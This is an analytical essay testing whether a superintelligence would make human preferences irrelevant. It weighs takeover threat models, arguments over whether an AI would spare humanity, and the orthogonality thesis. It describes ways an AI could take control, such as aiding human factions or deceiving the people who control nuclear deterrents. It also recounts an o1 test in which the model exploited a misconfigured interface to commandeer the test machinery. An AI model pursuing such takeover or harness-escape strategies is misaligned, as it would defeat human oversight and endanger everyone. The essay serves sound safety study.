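An AI might take over by siding with some humans against others. When some members of Katja Grace's reading group objected that the Spanish conquistadors had relied on local allies, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too. He said its takeover might look from outside like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them, and that the AI would somehow be in charge when the war ended. Another member argued that a project wouldn't need to control most of the world economy, because a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern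 hemisphere, might be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less tentative, and call their chapter on the subject "We'd Lose". According to the online *Resources for Chapter 6* of their book, the chapter answers the objections that a machine can't do much from inside a computer, that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, and that a decisive technological advantage would take a long time to develop. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. But according to a review in Lawfare, the book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

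It is easy to assume, without noticing, that an AI could enforce its preferences whatever humans do. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses the premise that if an AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will succeed. If "capable" means able to succeed whatever humans do, the premise is close to true by definition, and the difficulty is all in showing that an AI will have this capability. If it means only able to succeed against a typical human response, the premise could easily be false.

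### The case that it would not

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) collects doubts about whether superhuman AI could overpower humanity. Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is a much lower standard than superintelligence.

Grace's main objection is that humans didn't come to dominate the world through individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from what a whole society has learned and saved up. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A machine twice as clever as von Neumann might speed up some research a great deal, but it wouldn't match a civilisation. Grace admits that AI systems would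 probably be better than humans at absorbing what society knows and at coordinating with each other, so this objection may only change how they gain power.

She also doubts that intelligence reliably outweighs other advantages, such as money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ. Humans competing against an AI system would also have AI tools of their own.

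Some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than humans can, because chaos limits any forecaster. If politics and war are similarly chaotic, plans only slightly more complicated than present ones would soon fail as unforeseen events piled up.

The speed of the transition also matters. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted in the reading group in 2014 that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant AI company's assets than the company was to seize the rest of the world's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise.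 For example, if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. But he considered such an abrupt change fairly unlikely, and without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Rendall and colleagues report related doubts from specialists in international relations. Even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything, which takes time. Rivals close behind may also steal the leader's advances, so its advantage doesn't last.

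The most specific objection comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. During the Cold War, as *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes, whichever superpower attacked first could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. Some analysts worry that AI could remove this threat by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that nothing could get through. Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

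If he is right, humans have a response that makes every hostile action by the AI end in ruin. Using it would ruin them too, so it couldn't get them the future they want, but it could stop the AI from getting an intact Earth. In the table's terms, they would have a power to block.

However, Fearon's argument is mainly about states deterring each other, and an AI that no state controls is harder to deter. The threat works only if the system would mind losing something on Earth, and if it can't deceive, persuade or hack the people who would launch the missiles. A system with copies in every country, including the one that owns the missiles, might be very hard to threaten. Deterrence also depends on the system's attitude to risk. One member of the reading group observed that a government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of dominating the world and being destroyed, but a machine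 that valued the resources of the distant future might accept it.

### The replies, and which doubts remain

Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon also asks how anyone could usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

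The gorilla comparison suggests that any table humans draw up will leave out some of the AI's options, which is a good reason not to feel safe. But it isn't evidence that one of the missing options would defeat the deterrent. Gorillas would be wrong to conclude that humans can do anything, since humans can't travel faster than light or forecast next year's storms. Taken alone, the comparison should make people less confident that the deterrent would work and also less confident that it would fail.

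One reply to the doubts about speed comes from Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, whose abstract appears in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. They argue that even a gradual increase in AI capabilities could eventually disempower humans, without any coordinated attempt by the systems to seize power, because machines would become more competitive than people at nearly everything society needs. This is a serious worry, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could enforce its preferences. Humans could lose their influence this way without any single superintelligence being able to get whatever it wanted, and the outcome might be one that neither humans nor machines preferred.

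Most of the doubts about decisive power apply to the transition, and they weaken as the gap in ability grows. Grace, for example, says that AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. The comparison of Alice with Bob hardly applies to a system equivalent to many societies, with its own stock of discoveries. A rival's spies can copy designs only if the rival can understand and build them. Factories take time to construct, and until a system has its own, it may depend on people to keep its power stations and chip plants running. A delay of twenty years would matter a great deal to the people living through it, but it wouldn't stop the system from eventually gaining decisive power.

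Other limits would hold at any level of intelligence. They include the laws of physics, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, and the impossibility of improving on perfect play in a game. But a limit on the AI is useful to humans only if they can exploit it. For example, the AI's inability to forecast the weather perfectly doesn't help the residents keep the lake full. Their coin toss did protect them half the time, because the AI couldn't predict it and had to choose between the pumps and the river. With ten times the equipment, the AI could overwhelm the guards at both, and the coin toss would no longer protect the residents.

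The nuclear deterrent is the hardest case to classify. The physics of the ocean might keep submarines hidden however clever the searcher is. But submarines need crews, repairs and orders, and a system with enough time could target those instead. Fearon's doubt may therefore still apply to a system far beyond human ability, at least for a while.

It is therefore doubtful that the first systems to surpass humans could enforce their preferences whatever others do. The premise is much more plausible for a system that greatly exceeds humans in everything and has had time to build. Even then, nobody has shown it to be true, because the definition of a superintelligence refers only to cognitive performance. If the definition also required the ability to overpower everyone, the premise would be trivially true, but it would be much less clear that anyone will ever build a superintelligence.

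### What partial power does to the argument

Suppose the system can guarantee its favourite outcome with probability *p*, and acts accordingly. That outcome then has a probability of at least *p* whatever humans do, so humans have a say over at most the remaining 1 − *p*. In the lake case, *p* is 0.5 and the residents' say reaches the limit of 0.5, because guarding either the pumps or the river lowers the chance of a drained lake from 1 to 0.5. Line 5 is false whenever *p* is below 1 and humans can affect what remains.

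If *p* is 0.99, humans have a say of only 0.01. In the earlier example, where outcomes ranged from 0 for extinction to 100 for flourishing, that makes a human decision worth at most 1 point. A defender of the argument could then weaken line 5 to say that human preferences make almost no difference. To draw a conclusion about whether the outcome matters, they would also need a weaker version of Relevance, on which outcomes matter to people only in proportion to how much people can influence them. That version confuses having a stake with having a say, just as the original does.

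Power that is limited in scope damages the argument more. If a system can take the galaxy but not Earth, line 5 may be true of the galaxy, but people's preferences still help to determine what happens on Earth, where nearly everything they care about is. If it can block some outcomes but can't force the one it wants, humans lose some possible futures but still help to choose among the rest. For example, a system might be able to prevent anyone from switching it off but still need people to run its factories to get what it most wants. They could then ask for something in return for their cooperation.

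## How much of what humans want a superintelligence would override

Even a superintelligence that could get whatever it wanted would override human wishes only where it wanted something different. A landlord who can repaint every kitchen in a building may not care what colour they are, so the tenants choose. Under the Use premise, a superintelligence is never indifferent in this way, because it has a definite preference about everything humans care about.

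### Who decides when the AI doesn't mind

Serial dictatorship is a rule for making a choice by consulting people in order of priority. The first person picks the outcomes they like best. If several tie, the second person picks their favourites among those, and so on. Students follow this rule when they choose dormitory rooms in order of age. *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) studies a version that draws the order at random. A superintelligence with decisive power would always go first, as Arrow's dictator does, but serial dictatorship also specifies who decides when the first party is indifferent.

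Suppose an AI wants to build a computing centre near the lake, and the possible outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Value to the AI | Value to the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Large centre, lake kept | 10 | 80 |
| Large centre, lake drained | 10 | 0 |
| Small centre, lake kept | 6 | 90 |
| No centre, lake kept | 0 | 100 |

The AI ranks the first two outcomes equally, so the residents choose between them and keep their lake. They would prefer the small centre or no centre, but they can't get either. Still, if they had wanted farmland instead of a lake, they could have had it. Their preferences therefore make a difference, so line 5 of the argument is false.

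Now suppose that the dry lake bed would hold a few extra cables, which makes draining the lake worth 10.000001 to the AI. The AI is no longer indifferent, so it drains the lake whatever the residents want. They lose 80 points so that it can gain a millionth of a point. Under serial dictatorship, any strict preference the AI has overrides the residents, however small its gain.

An AI that is indifferent to humans can still prefer some outcomes to others. The AI in this example cares nothing about the lake or the residents, and it drains the lake for the sake of the cables. An AI would probably rarely be exactly indifferent between the outcomes people care about, because most things people want take up land, energy or matter that has other uses. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube would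 satisfy both, but they are rivals if both projects might fail for lack of energy.

### Whether tiny differences would count

The residents would do better if the AI accepted any outcome close enough to its best. If it ignores differences smaller than 0.001, the residents get their lake back. If it accepts any outcome within 5 points of its best, they can have the small centre too.

Grace gives some reasons why a superintelligence might not try to control everything. An agent that always does whatever scores highest on one consistent measure will usually try to control everything that affects the score, but useful machines needn't work like this. She imagines a house-tidying robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house without looking for new ways to do so. A more sophisticated system might plan and forecast like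 someone trying to make Walmart profitable, yet never consider building nanotechnology to manipulate the customers. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI may have the same preference. Even an agent that maximises a single measure might have a goal that is easy to satisfy, or care only about the near future.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) expects a superintelligence to leave much less room for what humans want. He says that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training a system on harder and harder problems trains it to be persistent. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model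 o1 had to break into some software and steal a secret text. Because of a fault in the test, the software had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a misconfigured interface that let it control the test's own machinery. It then restarted the software with a command that printed out the secret text.

The test is good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue goals in ways nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that they will seek unlimited amounts of anything, since the goal in the test was to obtain one piece of text.

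Yudkowsky has two further arguments that address slack more directly. An AI that is satisfied with "good enough" might build a successor that isn't, just as a very lazy person with access to tireless genies might put them to work. And if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, the AI will want all the energy there is if a little more would always advance even one of them. These arguments suggest that slack could be hard to preserve, though they don't show that it is impossible. Slack would also have to exist in every system powerful enough to matter, or in systems able to restrain the others, because a single superintelligence that wanted all the sunlight could take it from people regardless of what the others preferred.

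### Giving human interests a small weight

An AI without slack might still spare the lake if it cared slightly about the residents. Let *r*(*o*) be how well outcome *o* serves its other aims and *v*(*o*) how good the outcome is for humans. Suppose that the AI chooses the outcome with the highest score, where

score(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + *w* × *v*(*o*)

and *w* is the weight it gives to humans. Let *L* be what humans lose if the AI doesn't spare them, and *c* what it costs the AI's other aims to do so. Sparing them gets the higher score when

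*w* × *L* > *c*

In the lake example, *L* is 80 and *c* is 0.000001, so the AI keeps the lake if *w* is greater than 0.0000000125, or one part in 80 million. If *w* is exactly zero, concern for humans never justifies sacrificing any of the AI's other aims. If *w* is positive but too small to justify any sacrifice the AI actually faces, the AI considers the residents only when its other aims leave a tie, as in serial dictatorship. A larger *w* gives humans some protection even without a tie, up to a sacrifice of *w* × *L*.

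The condition makes it possible to ask how much concern humans would need from a real superintelligence. One common way to estimate the cost starts from sunlight. A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and would have to leave a gap for Earth. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of its own radius *R*, which has an area of π*R*². At Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². With *R* = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the fraction is

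π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If *c* is that fraction of everything the AI values, and *L* is 1 on the same scale, then *w* must exceed about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Keeping people alive would take much less energy than lighting the whole planet. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, which is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing food would take more energy, because plants turn only a little of the light they receive into food.

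### The dispute over a cheap act of mercy

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replies by comparing Earth's share of sunlight to the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion. That fraction comes to $77.18, and Arnault won't send it to a stranger just because he can easily afford to. He could spend $77 on a biscuit, but he would do so because he wanted the biscuit. Even if he spent $77 each on things at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend money on.

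Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of $170 billion and more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Others answered that he gives to causes he chose for his own reasons, and that humans would be only one of countless causes a superintelligence could choose. One of them imagined a distant successor to the GPT models refusing to spare Earth because all the earlier models would then want a planet too. The objectors replied that humans have a special claim because they started the process, and that the AI has to decide what to do with them because they already exist.

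Yudkowsky is right that if *w* is zero, a superintelligence won't spare people just because doing so would take few resources, but his comparison can't show that *w* is zero.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, also assumes an AI that is truly indifferent to humans. He argues that such an AI could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, and that enclosing the Sun would be enough to kill people because Earth would freeze. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented, and which are still around because some people enjoy having them. Soares says an AI that enjoyed having humans around in this way wouldn't kill them, but he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

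Christiano replied in a comment on the essay that Soares should have given numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay. An AI that expands as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano thought that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies.

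Christiano argued that sparing humans would take so few of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference about whether they live or die would matter more to it than those resources. He thought most human societies would devote far more than a trillionth of their resources, which for humanity as a whole is about $100 a year, to many things, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected most minds to have messy preferences, so an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, rather than 99%.

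Soares replied that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he suspected that it would build an "optimized" copy to suit its own tastes, which he counted as killing people. He wasn't confident that humanity would get no future at all, and said the essay was meant to explain only why an indifferent AI would kill people. The two therefore agree about most of what follows if *w* is zero, but disagree about how likely an AI is to care about actual people in a way those people would accept.

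### What the estimates of deaths rest on

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects about 50% of the people then living to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
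| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The figures are roughly consistent. If the causes are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%, a little below his 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the total expected share of people who die to 51%.

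Greenblatt's estimate rests on guesses, and he calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The most important guess is about whether AIs would spare people during their industrial expansion. Like Christiano, he thinks that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. He sees an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that people are safe from the expansion. He then lowers the 20% to 15%, because some AIs might care much more.

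The 85% includes both AIs that themselves care about people and AIs that spare people because others, such as aliens they might later meet, would reward them for it. In the comments under the post, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at only about 35%. Without any reward, the chance that a small motivation would save people from the expansion would be about 0.35 × 0.85, or 30%. Much of his optimism therefore depends on trade between AIs and other powerful agents, which nobody has observed. He also said that he had become somewhat less optimistic, and that rapid industrial expansion might have a 35% chance of killing more than half of humanity. One reader who accepted the general reasoning put the chance that AIs would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%.

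Another reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* questioned whether an agent that cares slightly about something would spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that gives up one galaxy out of a billion to preserve Earth loses only a billionth of its resources, but it still loses a galaxy.

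The objection is right for some kinds of preference and wrong for others. Suppose that an AI has resources *R* and that sparing people takes a fraction *f* of them. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, sparing people costs it *fR*, which grows as it gets richer. With a billion galaxies and *f* equal to a billionth, the cost is one galaxy, and the AI spares people only if they are worth more to it than that. If the value of its resources instead grows as the logarithm of *R*, the cost is

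ln *R* − ln((1 − *f*)*R*) = −ln(1 − *f*) ≈ *f*

and this stays the same however rich the AI becomes. Such an AI has diminishing returns, as people do when each extra dollar matters less to them than the last.

Greenblatt answered that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. He meant that an agent could care enough to spend a billionth of its resources, however large they turned out to be. He thinks people often care this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not spare anyone. A critic in the discussion thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring how large the stakes are. It is unclear who is right, because a superintelligence would correct a reluctance to kill if it were a mistake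 about quantities, but not if it were a value in its own right.

### Dangers that remain when sparing people is cheap

People might also be a threat to the AI. Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching for this indefinitely. The risk could matter much more to the AI than the sunlight it would give up by leaving Earth alone. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that people would make the AI lose everything it values, leaving them alone would mean an expected loss of one millionth of that value. That fraction is over 2,000 times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth.

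However, this motive is strongest in AIs that don't yet have decisive power. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He was more worried about weak AI systems killing people while taking over, perhaps by carrying out threats to make others back down. Greenblatt likewise expects more deaths in a takeover by less powerful systems, though he notes that an AI might spare people for a while to keep human allies. This danger is therefore smaller if the Power premise is true.

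AIs could also kill people as a side effect. Christiano finds it more plausible that people would die because rapid industrialisation ruined Earth's climate than because an AI enclosed the Sun. He thinks the most likely cause of human deaths after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs. Moving a few days faster barely increases what the AIs can gain in total, but it may win one of them a much larger share, so how much an AI gives up by sparing people depends on how close the race is. An impatient AI would also lose more by waiting. If a month's delay lost it one part in a million of what it could gain, instead of one in a billion, it would need to care a thousand times as much about people to spare them.

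An AI might care enough to spare people and still not do it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that are unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these would take few resources. He thinks AIs might be better at this, but finds it plausible, though unlikely, that they would never act to spare people.

An AI might also care about people in a way they would hate. An AI that wants humans to exist can choose the least resource-intensive thing it counts as a human. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, keeping people alive in shelters would take even less, and running digital copies of their brains might take only about a trillionth. An AI willing to use a hundred-billionth might therefore choose the copies and let the oceans boil. One reader suggested that an easily made fake might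 satisfy a preference for living humans, as a soft toy can satisfy a child who wants a pet.

Greenblatt counts some of these outcomes as deaths. His definition includes copying people against their will, unless they would accept it on reflection, and altering them so much that they become very different people. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they strongly approve of it. By this standard, the lake's residents might count as dead if the AI changed them enough, even if they said they were happy.

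Soares and Christiano argued about how people would treat a weaker species. Soares thought that if humans met young alien civilisations, they would be more inclined to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than to give them what they wanted. Christiano replied that if the aliens hated the help on offer, most people would notice and try something else. He doubted that only a very rare kind of concern would keep someone from murdering the creatures they were trying to help. Soares remained sceptical, but the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them to suit itself.

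### Being spared without having a say

A superintelligence might spare people because it likes having them around, as some people like having horses around. This gives *w* a positive value, but the AI would keep humans alive even if they all wanted to die. It might instead spare them because it gives weight to what they want, in which case the outcome can change when their wishes change. This second kind of AI can satisfy the Use premise, but it violates Independence.

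An AI that simply likes having humans around could still leave them many decisions. Once it has set aside Earth and its sunlight for them, it may have no reason to care whether people there keep a lake, whom they marry or how they govern themselves. These choices don't affect its other aims, because it has already given up the resources. For such an AI, the Use premise would hold for nearly everything in the universe but not for most of what people decide in their own lives. But if the AI cared about exactly what its humans were like, it could override even their smallest choices while giving up almost nothing.

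## Where a superintelligence's preferences come from

The Independence premise is that a superintelligence's preferences do not depend on human preferences. People tend to express this by saying that a superintelligence will want what it wants regardless, which can mean regardless of what humans want once it exists, or regardless of anything humans did before then.

Suppose the residents can train a system either to keep lakes or to make farmland. Once it is running, nobody can change its goals or stop it.

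| Training | Residents later want the lake | Residents later want farmland |
|---|---|---|
| To keep lakes | lake kept | lake kept |
| To make farmland | lake drained | lake drained |

How the residents trained the system determines the outcome, even if they later want something different. Similarly, someone who has a change of mind after posting a letter can't change its contents.

Let *h*₀ be what humans want and do before the system exists, and *h*₁ what they want and do afterwards. In the table, the system's preferences *m* vary with *h*₀ but not with *h*₁. Line 5 of the argument covers human preferences at any time, so it is true only if *m* is also the same for every *h*₀. Line 5 is therefore false. It is still false if two differently trained machines count as two different superintelligences, but the choice of training is then a counterexample to Inevitability instead of Independence.

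### The idle argument

An ancient argument moves in a similar way from a settled outcome to the pointlessness of acting beforehand. Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum site gives in Latin and English. He says philosophers called it the idle argument because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all in life. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, sets out its general form. In the case of an illness, it runs:

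1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Ferreira explains that the first premise implies that the doctor isn't necessary for recovery, and the second that the doctor isn't sufficient. Cicero adds that the argument doesn't need the word "fate", because it is no stronger or weaker if it has always been either true or false that you will recover.

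Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he needed a reply. He said that some events are fated only together with others. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, a patient's calling the doctor may be just as fated as the recovery. Ferreira discusses further examples preserved by Diogenianus, an ancient critic of Chrysippus, including a boxer who is going to leave the ring without a scratch. It would be absurd for him to fight with his arms down because of this, since the prediction depends on how well he guards himself.

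Someone might argue that there is no point in training the superintelligence to care about lakes, because it will either keep the lake or it won't.

- Grant that one of the two will happen, and that it is already settled which.
- Suppose the system will keep the lake. It doesn't follow that it would have done so without the training. It may be going to keep the lake because people will have trained it to, and then the training and the keeping are fated together.
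- Suppose instead that it will drain the lake. It doesn't follow that training would have been useless. People may be going to neglect the training, and then the neglect and the draining are fated together.
- So the words "whether or not" in the first two premises need some support besides the fact that the outcome is settled. Without that support, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The reply doesn't show that training works. Training might fail, just as some doctors don't help their patients. A superintelligence might also keep the lake without being trained to, just as some patients recover without a doctor. This differs from Milo's case, because wrestling by definition requires an opponent.

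If a system already has decisive power and can't be persuaded to give up its plan to drain a lake, it will drain the lake whether or not the residents protest. This conclusion depends on the system's power and fixed goals, so it applies only to what people do after the system has both.

Ancient critics thought Chrysippus attributed too much to fate. Diogenianus objected that if a cloak survives because its owner looks after it, its survival depends on the owner and not on fate. Chrysippus held that its survival does depend on the owner, but that fate includes whatever depends on us. Carneades, whom Cicero quotes, argued that if earlier causes produce everything, nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the idle argument as a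 real problem for the Stoics.

These disputes matter for free will, but assessing line 5 doesn't require settling them. Line 5 is false if the outcome would have been different had humans wanted and done something different. That can be true even if earlier causes determined what they wanted. Someone who insists that people have no power over anything must also say that they have no power over everyday acts such as boiling an egg, so on that view superintelligence presents no special problem.

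Chrysippus allowed that some facts are simple, meaning they hold whatever anyone does. His example was that Socrates will die on a certain day. Scholars find this puzzling, because Socrates' death seems to have depended on the hemlock. Ferreira reports David Sedley's suggestion that Socrates would have died that day one way or another. If he had escaped from prison, he might have been caught again or fallen ill on the road. Susanne Bobzien objects that nobody could then tell which facts are simple, so a patient could refuse a doctor on the ground that his own death might be a simple fact.

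A defender of Independence needs many ways of building a superintelligence to lead to the same preferences, just as many paths lead to Socrates' death on Sedley's reading. Bobzien's objection applies here too, since anyone can claim that an outcome is one of the simple ones. The defender would need a reason why different starting points led to the same goals.

### Whether intelligence settles the goals

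The best-known view about intelligence and goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) presents in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely.

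Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, narrows the thesis by excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

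One of Armstrong's arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the consequences of actions. An AI of ordinary human ability, with any goal *G*, could be connected to this oracle. It would list the actions open to it, ask the oracle about the consequences of each, and choose the one that serves *G* best. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal *G*. Anyone who thinks that superintelligences can have only a few goals must therefore say that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would stop working when connected to an AI with the wrong goal. That would be strange, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions.

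Armstrong also argues that builders would resist any drift towards a common set of goals. A builder who wants *G* has a reason to make sure that the machine has the same goal, and an AI with that goal has a reason to preserve it each time it improves itself. Superintelligences would all have to converge despite every attempt by builders and AIs to prevent it. Armstrong repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, to illustrate that greater ability does not by itself produce moral goals.

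Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't determine a superintelligence's goals, so something else must, and what its builders do is an obvious candidate. This makes the thesis weak support for Independence, even though it can sound like support because people often cite it to show that a superintelligence needn't share human goals. But the thesis doesn't imply that builders can get the goals they want. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to produce, and Armstrong concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for the machines people could build. He thinks it is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

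Armstrong (2012) argued in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* that if every superintelligence inevitably came to follow some true code of morality, its creators could do nothing to prevent this. In the notation above, *m* would be the same for every *h*₀. Convergence would therefore give Independence the support it needs, and anyone reassured by convergence has to accept that people could never choose a superintelligence's goals.

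The readers who commented on his post mostly accepted the inference but disagreed about its importance. One said that people who believe in convergence already accept that the machine would be uncontrollable, and that they approve of what it would do. Another thought people would still have reasons to control a system before it discovered morality, for instance to stop it from destroying the Earth. A third pointed out that a process can head in a general direction while its exact path depends on where it starts. If two superintelligences agreed that cruelty is wrong but disagreed about lakes, their makers would still have influenced something people care about.

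Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that even if Bostrom is right that almost any combination of goals and intelligence could exist, the only workable method of building a superintelligence might allow very few of them. Evolving programs or copying human brains might be such methods. The builders would then have little choice about the goals, though they could still decline to use the method.

### Petersen's case for convergence on ethics

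In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that a superintelligence might become ethical without anyone making it so. Most of his premises are ones that Bostrom accepts.

It is hard to state a goal completely. A company that wanted a machine to maximise paperclips would have to say whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether something is still a paperclip if no paper is left to clip. Nobody could write down all the answers beforehand, so the system would have to learn its goal.

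But learning needs a standard of correctness, and a standard for judging final goals seems to be another, more basic goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that the system can use coherence as its standard, fitting its possible goals and its beliefs together so that they conflict as little as possible. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide learning but too formal to be a goal itself.

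A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so a coherent system would treat both as continuing its project. Petersen adds that it would also see itself as continuing the purposes its designers had when they built it. A system built to make paperclips would therefore work out that people wanted them for holding paper together, and make useful ones.

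Petersen argues that even if the designer is wicked, the system would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, because no sharp line separates her goals from those of the people around her. He thinks this search for coherence is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He summarises his argument as five claims from Bostrom and one of his own. If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.82, since 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30. But they aren't equally likely, and the step from the system's goals back to its designers' goals looks weakest. A system may understand what its makers had in mind and still have no reason to adopt it. Many people know that natural selection shaped them to have descendants and are content to have none. A coherent system could also be cruel. Petersen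 cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

Petersen also admits an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely. If someone could define a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to exact tolerances, a system might maximise the number of such paperclips without having to learn anything about what it wants. He says people would still be in serious trouble in that case.

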